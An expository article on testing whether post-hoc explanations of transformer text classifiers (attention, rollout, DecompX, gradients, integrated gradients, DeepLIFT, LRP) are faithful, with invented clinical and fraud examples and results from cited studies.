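# Testing whether post-hoc explanations of transformer text classifiers are faithful, in healthcare, finance and elsewhere

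## What a post-hoc explanation is and what makes it faithful

A text classifier sorts passages into a fixed set of categories. It may assign a billing code to a hospital note, or mark a message to a bank as probable fraud. Many of these classifiers are transformers, neural networks with a hundred million or more learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision just by reading those numbers. A post-hoc explanation is an estimate of which words drove a particular prediction, made afterwards by applying a separate method to the trained model. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did on that text. It needs measuring because an explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model.

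### From text to a probability

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the 2018 model that set the pattern for this family, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. ModernBERT, a newer design, has 50,368, which helps with clinical terms. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adapted that design to medical text. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that serves as the token's starting representation.

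The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position by mixing in information from other positions, using weights that a mechanism called attention computes separately for each text. An encoder model such as BERT mixes in both directions, so the representation of "cough" can include information from the "no" before it and the "since Tuesday" after it. By the last layer, that representation no longer stands for "cough" alone, which is partly why it is hard to trace a prediction back to single words.

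BERT-type models place a special marker token in front of the text and classify the whole text from the final representation at that position, h. The classification layer multiplies h by a learned matrix W and adds an offset b, so z = Wh + b gives one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by dividing each class's exp(z) by the total of exp(z) over all classes. If the logits are 2.0 for "pneumonia" and −0.75 for "no pneumonia", the probability of pneumonia is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.47), or 0.94. When several labels can apply to one document, the model converts each logit to a probability separately. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used this arrangement to predict which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case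 involves.

The weights come from two rounds of training, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes for encoders in general. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in a corpus of billions of words. In fine-tuning, developers add the small classification layer and train the model on labelled examples of the task. A few thousand examples are typically enough.

Older encoders accept only 512 tokens. About 80 percent of the court judgments in El Kacemi and colleagues' training data exceeded that limit, so they kept the first 256 tokens and the last 256 and dropped the middle. Nothing in the dropped text can have influenced the prediction, even if a lawyer would consider it important. The medical model of Sounack and colleagues accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for entire clinical notes.

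### Why encoders are still in use

The best-known language models of 2026 are generative systems, much larger than encoders, that write text token by token and can classify a document when prompted. Encoders are still used, largely because they cost less and give organisations more control. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. On news topics the encoders scored 94 to 95 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives every class equal weight, and the best prompted model scored 91. On film reviews the prompted models led by one to four points. Classifying a million reviews cost 12 to 33 dollars with an encoder and 843 to 2,120 dollars with a prompted model. An organisation can also run an encoder on its own machines, keep the version fixed, and get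 an exact probability for each class, which hosted models often do not provide.

Encoders also mostly match or beat large language models on financial and clinical text. Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, had models sort synthetic disclosures into 11 types of internal contradiction. A fine-tuned encoder with 300 million parameters got 61.9 percent right, GPT-5.4 got 61.3 percent from a prompt, and an adapted model with 27 billion parameters got 62.9 percent. The encoder took about four minutes to train, and the 27-billion-parameter model took two and a half hours. In radiology reports, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, found that BERT-type models trained on expert labels detected negated findings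 slightly better than GPT-5.3 Chat (F1 of 0.982 to 0.985, against 0.974). *Domain-specific versus general large language models* reports that an encoder also did best at extracting clinical terms, while the Llama models took 23 to 95 times as long.

Accuracy alone, though, is no longer a safe reason to choose an encoder. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used notes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict death in hospital. DeepSeek-R1, with no task-specific training, scored 90.75 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. The best fine-tuned encoder scored 87.97, even though its pretraining had included notes from the same database. In finance, *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that small generative models could beat FinBERT, an encoder built for financial text, with little or no training data.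 Hospitals can also run DeepSeek's open models in-house, so privacy is not a decisive reason to choose an encoder either.

Encoders are still unusually convenient to explain. Many explanation methods must read the model's internal values or rerun the model on hundreds of altered copies of one document. At Valdes Gonzalez's prices, classifying five hundred altered copies of a film review with an encoder costs about a cent.

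### Scores, rationales and heat maps

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's overall behaviour. An example of a local explanation is "This note received the code for diabetes mainly because of the word *metformin*." An example of a global one is "The model generally treats drug names as evidence of diagnoses," which a single note could never establish. The word-level methods discussed here give local explanations.

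The basic output of these methods is the attribution score, a number that estimates how much a token contributed to the prediction. With some methods, a score can be positive if the token pushed the model towards the class or negative if it pushed the model away. A rationale is a set of tokens singled out as the reason for the prediction, without scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats scores and rationales together because people usually derive a rationale by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, describes two alternatives: keeping the highest-scoring unbroken stretch of text, which is easier to read, or showing all the scores as shading in a heat map. A rationale leaves out the relative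 weight of its tokens, so someone reading a two-word rationale can't tell whether one word counted ten times as much as the other.

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build the explanation into the model. In a select-then-predict model, one component selects part of the text as a rationale, and a second classifies from that rationale alone. Chrysostomou notes that such models are mostly less accurate than a classifier trained on the full text, which is one reason post-hoc methods remain attractive.

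### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later work relies on this distinction. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

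An invented case shows how much the two properties can differ. A hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on its own notes. The chest unit, where nearly everyone admitted has pneumonia, uses a template headed "Chest Unit Admission Form 4", while the other wards type their notes freehand. The classifier comes to depend on the header because it predicts the label so well. Its accuracy looks excellent on new notes from the same hospital, where the header also predicts pneumonia. One new note reads: "Chest Unit Admission Form 4. Man, 71, three days of cough and fever. Crackles at right base." The hospital's engineers test some variations of it.

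| Text given to the classifier | Probability of pneumonia (invented) |
|---|---|
| The full note | 0.94 |
| The note without "cough" | 0.93 |
| The note without "crackles" | 0.89 |
| The note without the header | 0.22 |
| The header above a note about a sprained ankle | 0.88 |

Suppose one explanation method highlights "cough". A doctor would find this plausible, since cough is a symptom of pneumonia, but the explanation is unfaithful because the word made almost no difference to this classifier's output. Another method highlights the header. This explanation is faithful, though it looks like a malfunction to the doctor because a form number is not evidence of disease. A doctor who trusts the first explanation will keep trusting the classifier until the hospital redesigns its forms and the classifier starts to miss pneumonia. A developer who sees the second explanation can find the fault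 and retrain the model.

An explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular model. If the classifier had been trained on notes from forty hospitals that shared no template, highlighting "cough" in the same note might have been faithful. Chrysostomou gives the example of a film review that reads "What an amazing performance !!!". A person would pick "amazing" as the reason for the positive label, but a model may have used the exclamation marks.

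This is why Jacovi and Goldberg don't want faithfulness measured by human agreement. If the hospital graded explanations by their overlap with phrases that doctors had marked as evidence, "cough" would score well and the header would score zero, when the header should score higher. They also object to grading explanations by usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Plausibility and usefulness are worth measuring, but a high score on either is not evidence of faithfulness.

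Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read must leave out most of the computation, so on some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. Even the header explanation is incomplete, because deleting "crackles" lowers the probability by five points. A researcher who searches long enough can therefore find a counterexample to any method and declare it unfaithful, and they regard the many papers that do this as unproductive. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. They offered no formula for this and left it to the field as a challenge.

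Six years later, researchers still do not agree on a single measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They argue that this definition leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original. Defining faithfulness by behaviour is more practical than defining it by a "reasoning process", because anyone with access to a model can change its input and record the output, while it is debatable whether a network reasons at all.

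### Why there is no answer key

A hospital can check a coding model against the codes that human coders assigned, but it has no comparable reference for checking an explanation. Researchers have no agreed way to translate a model's computation into a contribution for each word, even when they can see all of it. For example, the smaller version of Sounack and colleagues' medical encoder has 150 million parameters, all public, and an engineer can log every multiplication behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot supply the answers by hand, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The main exception is the artificial case in which researchers plant a shortcut like the header themselves, and so know in advance what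 the model ought to be using.

Every other test is indirect and checks for a consequence that should hold if the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use depend on three assumptions, none of which is certain to hold.

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. But at the invented hospital, a classifier that used the header and one that used symptoms might agree on nearly every note.
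- A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar, so their explanations should match. This is easier to refute than to confirm, and with text it is hard to say what counts as a small change, since adding "no" can reverse a diagnosis.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This licenses heat maps, and also the practice of erasing highlighted words to see whether the prediction moves. In "no evidence of pneumonia", however, the effect of "pneumonia" depends on "no". Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it.

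These tests cover three broad families of explanation methods. Attention methods use the model's attention weights as importance scores. Gradient methods calculate how sharply the class score responds to small changes in each token's embedding. Perturbation methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, remove or replace words, rerun the model and assign credit according to how the output changes. The most common check is the deletion test, which removes tokens in the order an explanation ranks them, or keeps only the top-ranked ones, and records the change in probability. Its standard scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Researchers also train models with planted shortcuts and check whether a method finds them. Consistency tests compare the explanations a method gives for near-identical texts or for models that behave alike.

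## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes attention weights every time it makes a prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. They are positive and add up to one, which makes them look like attribution scores. In 2019 researchers argued over whether a high weight shows that a word mattered to the prediction. Most of their evidence came from an older kind of network, and later tests on transformers have further weakened the case for using raw weights as explanations.

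### How a transformer computes the weights

Each layer contains several attention heads, which all do the same calculation with different learned numbers. A head multiplies the representation at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax:

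α(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

For example, the text "no cough" has three tokens, including the marker token that the model puts in front. If d is 4 and the query at "cough" is (1, 1, 0, 2), a set of invented keys gives the following weights for updating "cough".

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
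| "no" | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| "cough" | (1, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The head adds up the three value vectors in these proportions, and the layer adds the result to the vector already at the "cough" position. The weight of 0.67 on "no" describes how one head mixes information at one position. A high weight there seems sensible in a classifier that has to tell a symptom from its denial. However, the formula for the weight doesn't include the class, and the weight can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether "no" raised or lowered the probability of pneumonia.

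### From millions of weights to one heat map

The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a note of 500 tokens, each head produces a 500-by-500 table of weights, which makes 36 million weights in all. A heat map has only 500 numbers, one per token. The simplest way to get them is to take the last layer's weights for updating the marker token, which the model uses to classify the text, and average them over the heads.

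A large attention weight on a word's position in a later layer may not reflect that word alone, because earlier layers mix information between positions. In the example, the first layer mixes "no" into the "cough" position. If a later layer puts a large weight on that position, the heat map will shade "cough", even though some of the information the marker token received came from "no". After eleven layers, any position may hold information from every word in the note.

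Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention weights back to the input. They treat each weight as the fraction of information that passes from a position in one layer to a position in the next. Because each layer adds its output to what a position already held, they average the weight matrix W with the identity matrix I, giving A = 0.5W + 0.5I. To score a word, they multiply the adjusted weights along each path from the word to the marker token in the last layer, then add up the products. Multiplying the adjusted matrices layer by layer computes this sum over all paths at once.

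Suppose the classifier for "no cough" has two layers with one head each, and the table above shows the first layer. In the second layer, the marker token's raw weights are 0.2 on itself, 0.1 on "no" and 0.7 on "cough", which the adjustment changes to 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. In the first layer, the adjusted weights on "no" are 0.10 at the marker's position, 0.80 at its own position and 0.33 at the "cough" position (half of 0.67). The rollout score of "no" is therefore 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.33, or 0.22. If the adjusted first-layer weights on "cough" at the same three positions are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.62, its score is 0.31. The ratio of "cough" to "no" is seven to one in the last layer alone, but about three to two after rollout.

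Rollout still gives the same heat map for every class. Some developers instead use label-wise attention, which gives each label its own heat map. The model learns a query for each label and compares it with the final representation at every position to form a separate weighted average. A classifier with fifty billing codes therefore produces fifty heat maps per note. However, developers have to train this component as part of the classifier, and its weights still apply to representations in which earlier layers have mixed information from different positions.

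Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient can be applied to a trained model. The gradient is how fast the class score would change if that weight rose slightly. A weight of 0.70 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.07, while a weight of 0.20 with a gradient of 1.5 scores 0.30, so the smaller weight counts for more. A negative product means the weight counted against the class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores for each head, drops the negative contributions, and carries the result through all the layers to get one map per class.

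### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks. A BiLSTM processes the text word by word, once from each end, and produces one internal state per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the model classifies the text from that average. Each word has one weight, so a heat map can show the weights directly, without first reducing millions of them to one per word.

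Jain and Wallace held that an explanation should identify the words responsible for the output. They reasoned that attention weights could do this only if the weights agreed with other measures of importance and different weights would have led to a different prediction. Their seven classification tasks included film reviews, news, tweets about drug reactions, and hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens. The models classified the discharge summaries by whether the patient had diabetes, or by type of anaemia.

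Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradient scores and with the change in output when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation with gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. For a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ran from 0.65 to 0.81. They suspected the BiLSTM's correlations were lower because each of its states can contain information from the whole text. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), they and Ramin Mohammadi repeated the tests on hospital records and again found only modest correlations for BiLSTMs.

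Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth for word importance, and that hundreds of irrelevant words can add noise to the rankings being correlated. But noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and word deletion just as much, and on average those two agreed with each other clearly better than either agreed with attention.

Their other experiments changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely moved the prediction, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the model's own weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", with the same output. In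 the diabetes notes, however, shuffling changed the prediction a good deal when a summary carried the diabetes code, probably because a few words in such notes are close to conclusive.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights correctly rank the states entering the attention layer by importance to the decision, whatever those states contain. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and recorded whether the decision changed. In their hierarchical recurrent models, which weight whole sentences in the final attention layer, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a random one changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of documents. When only one of the two removals changed it, that was usually the removal of the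 highest weight, so the weights carried some information about importance.

Next they removed weights one at a time until the decision changed. Removing the highest weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient usually took fewer still. In every model with an encoder before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it was slower. In models with no encoder, where each weight applies to a single word with no information mixed in from other words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that such mixing is much of the problem.

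Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the premise behind the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so the weights can't be set freely for each text. Jain and Wallace had not produced a model that would compute their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention weights offer *an* explanation, which need not be the only one possible, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

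They ran four tests of their own, again on BiLSTMs. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights for every word and retrained the model. On the two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks because a classifier that hardly needs attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. In diabetes-task notes without the diagnosis, the weights already varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

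They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each text separately. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation, and measured how well it classified.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
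|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were far more useful than the alternative ones, so they are not arbitrary. It is less clear that this bears on faithfulness, because the test shows that the weights mark words that help *another* model do the task. In the invented pneumonia classifier, weights on "cough" and "crackles" might help a simple model even though the classifier itself relied on the form header.

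The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that models with the same predictions but different attention weights are a reason for caution if an explanation has to be faithful. They mainly defended attention as a plausible explanation, and plausibility needs to be tested on people. The two sides still disagree about how much freedom an experimenter should have in constructing alternative weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter have the stronger argument there. However, that argument does not counter the evidence from the poor correlations, which they never disputed.

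In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that the field was asking the wrong question, because methods already exist to show developers which words mattered. Most of these methods follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while attention weights capture only one point in it. Convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention weights, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also noted that random attention weights barely hurt text classifiers, whereas translation models get much worse without learned attention, so findings about classifiers may not apply to other tasks. They accepted that attention could be useful for other goals, such as highlighting text to help people work faster. Developers can train a model so that its attention weights look innocuous while its predictions still depend on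 words with little weight.

### What later tests on transformers add

None of the 2019 experiments used a transformer. The models had one or two attention layers, and the recurrent network underneath did most of the mixing of information between tokens. In a transformer, attention does much of this mixing, over many layers.

Abnar and Zuidema measured the effect in a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words, recorded the change in probability, and correlated the changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation averaged 0.69 in the first layer, was between −0.11 and 0.20 in the second to fifth layers, and was 0.29 in the last layer, which most heat maps use. Rollout raised the last layer's correlation to 0.71.

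Rollout helped much less on an ordinary sentiment classifier. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. This check used only 100 examples, but sentiment classifiers are closer than verb-prediction models to the classifiers that organisations use. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* also criticises the original evaluation for comparing rollout only with raw attention and using no benchmark independent of the model.

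Han, Lee and Lee (2025) made a broader comparison in *Contrast-CAT*. They fine-tuned BERT for four sentiment datasets and ran deletion tests on up to 2,000 reviews from each. Five of the methods were based on attention, including raw weights, rollout, and attention multiplied by its gradient. None of the five ranked in the top three when the researchers removed the highest-ranked tokens first. The top three were Contrast-CAT, AttCAT and TIS, which work mainly from the representations inside each layer. Contrast-CAT, which Han and colleagues designed, had an advantage because it generates many candidate heat maps and keeps those that do best in its own deletion test. AttCAT and TIS also beat the attention methods, without such a selection step.

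Attention maps can still suggest hypotheses, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), but researchers then have to check them by ablation, which means disabling part of the model and observing what changes.

### Following the vectors instead of the weights

What a head adds to a position depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of each vector after it is multiplied by its weight. Suppose that in "no cough" the transformed value vectors have lengths of 3.0 for the marker token, 0.3 for "no" and 2.0 for "cough". Multiplied by weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, they have lengths of 0.27, 0.20 and about 0.49. The word "no" has the largest weight but contributes the shortest vector.

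Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that commas, full stops and the separator tokens between passages received very large attention weights, much as punctuation does in hospital notes, but had short vectors. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the short vectors largely cancelled out the large weights. One interpretation is that a head puts its weight on a separator when it has nothing useful to add. Raw heat maps therefore look absurd partly because they ignore vector length.

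This approach, known as norm-weighted attention, covers a single layer and does not show whether a contribution is positive or negative. Two later methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, use the vectors to measure contributions within each layer, then combine the layers with rollout. Both still reduce each vector to a single number before combining layers, which loses the vector's direction. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the vectors separate throughout the model.

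DecompX starts from the fact that each input embedding belongs to one token. After the first layer, the representation at "cough" is a sum of three vectors, one from each token of the marked text. DecompX stores them separately and carries each one through every later step:

- In the attention step, it multiplies each token's vector by the same weights and matrices that the model used, then adds the vector that was already at the position.
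- Each layer also contains a feed-forward network with a curved function, which does not split neatly into a sum. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through zero that gives the same output for this particular input.
- The model adds fixed offsets, called biases, that belong to no token. DecompX divides them among the tokens, with larger shares for those whose vectors are long and point along the same line as the bias.
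- The classification layer turns each token's vector into a positive or negative contribution to every class.

DecompX's token contributions to a class add up to the class's logit, but how it divides the logit among the tokens is partly a convention. The slope of each straight line it uses to approximate an activation function depends on the full text, and it takes the attention weights as given. If "no" affects the prediction by changing a head's attention weights, DecompX leaves that effect out of the contribution of "no".

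Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX against other methods on BERT by masking the tokens that each method ranked highest. The table gives the AOPC, which is the average fall in the predicted class's probability over different amounts of masking. A higher AOPC is better. Integrated gradients, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real text.

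| Method | Film sentiment | Sentence inference | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX also did best when the researchers kept the top-ranked tokens instead of masking them. With only the top 10 percent of tokens left, accuracy on film sentiment fell by 2.6 points from 92.9, compared with 7.3 points for the next-best vector method and 15.6 for the best gradient method. Leaving the classification layer out of DecompX hurt its results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. Attention heat maps also leave out that layer, which connects the representations to a class.

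The comparison did not include raw attention, LIME or SHAP. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, including these three, and DecompX again came first on longer Yelp reviews. The paper rescales scores so that 0 is the worst possible ordering of the tokens and 1 is the best. DecompX scored 0.75 on a BERT model but 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, although both were sentiment classifiers trained on the same film reviews. All eight methods scored poorly on the RoBERTa model, and Edin and colleagues suspect that it combines words in ways that break the methods' simplifying assumptions.

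## Gradient and perturbation scores

Gradient and perturbation scores connect the words of a text directly to the class score, unlike raw attention weights. Two of these methods can give the same word very different scores without either being wrong, because they compare the text with different alternatives.

A small invented example shows how. A bank's fraud classifier receives the message "Account suspended, please verify" and depends on two cues, "suspended" and "verify". Let x1 be 1 if "suspended" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let x2 do the same for "verify". The classifier's output is:

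f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

The output is 0 with neither cue and 1 with one or both, so the cues are redundant. The message to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline input is (0, 0), a message with neither cue.

### Gradient and input times gradient

To compute a gradient, the software runs the classifier once, then works backwards from the class score to the embeddings, applying the chain rule at every layer. One backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to every number in every embedding. The plain gradient score, also called saliency, is this derivative, ∂f/∂x_i, or sometimes its absolute value. For the fraud message, ∂f/∂x1 = 1 − x2, which is 0 when "verify" is present. By symmetry, "verify" also scores 0.

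A gradient describes only very small changes around the actual text, so it can be small even when an input has a large effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened. This flattening, called saturation, also happens in the softmax function. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Developers can avoid softmax saturation by explaining logits instead of probabilities, but the layers below may still saturate.

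Input times gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. In a linear model such as 2x1 + 3x2, each product is exactly what that input adds to the output. In a neural network, each product estimates how much the output would fall if that input went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Both fraud cues still score 0, because each has an input value of 1 and a gradient of 0.

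The scores can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that outputs zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises in a straight line. As the input passes 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the unit's output has barely risen above zero. The calculation compensates by assigning −10 to the unit's fixed offset, which does not appear in a heat map.

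### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The model receives the baseline when α is 0 and the real text when α is 1. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the fraud classifier receives inputs of the form (α, α), where the gradient for "suspended" is 1 − α. This gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so each cue scores 0.5.

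The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the message and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient with respect to x_i. Integrating that rate along the line gives f(x) − f(x′), and each input's integrated gradient is its term in the sum.

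Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs, because a curved path between the same endpoints could give a different division with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. They tested the method on a classifier that predicted what type of answer a question needed. It highlighted "how many" in questions about numbers, as expected, but also the name "charles" as a reason for predicting a yes/no answer.

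### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also measures differences from a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It runs the model on the baseline and on the real text, and records how much each internal unit's value changed. For a unit with input change Δx and output change Δy, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the ratio Δy/Δx, which Shrikumar and colleagues call a multiplier. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios along each path through the network and adds up the products, as the chain rule does with gradients.

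A small network with h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and y = 1 − h can reproduce the fraud classifier's four on/off outputs. From the baseline to the message, the inner sum falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The gradient of h at the message, by contrast, is 0. Each cue changes the inner sum by −1, and y subtracts h, so the score per cue is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

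These scores also add up to the change from the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on digit images and simulated DNA, using networks without attention layers. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, which a rule for single-input units does not cover. Software that applies DeepLIFT to transformers has to handle these products another way, so two implementations may give different scores.

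### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it backwards as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj) · R_j

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls this requirement the conservation property.

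*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the basic form of LRP reduces to input times gradient when every activation function is piecewise linear. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation, which need their own LRP rules. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) started from input times gradient and identified where it breaks conservation.

Conservation fails most severely in layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. Doubling all the numbers leaves the normalised result almost unchanged, so the sum of input times gradient is nearly zero. The fraction of relevance remaining is 1 − V/(V + ε), where V is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant. If V is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only 0.001 percent remains. Individual scores can still be large if they cancel, which may be why input times gradient remains usable as a ranking.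 Conservation also fails in attention, because a token affects both the vectors that a head mixes and the weights it uses to mix them.

Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass, then computing input times gradient as usual. This takes one extra line of code for each. They tested the method by starting from a text of "unknown word" tokens and restoring the original words, highest-ranked first. The scores below are the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

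| Ranking | Film review sentences | Full film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| Input times gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. The comparison didn't include integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP.

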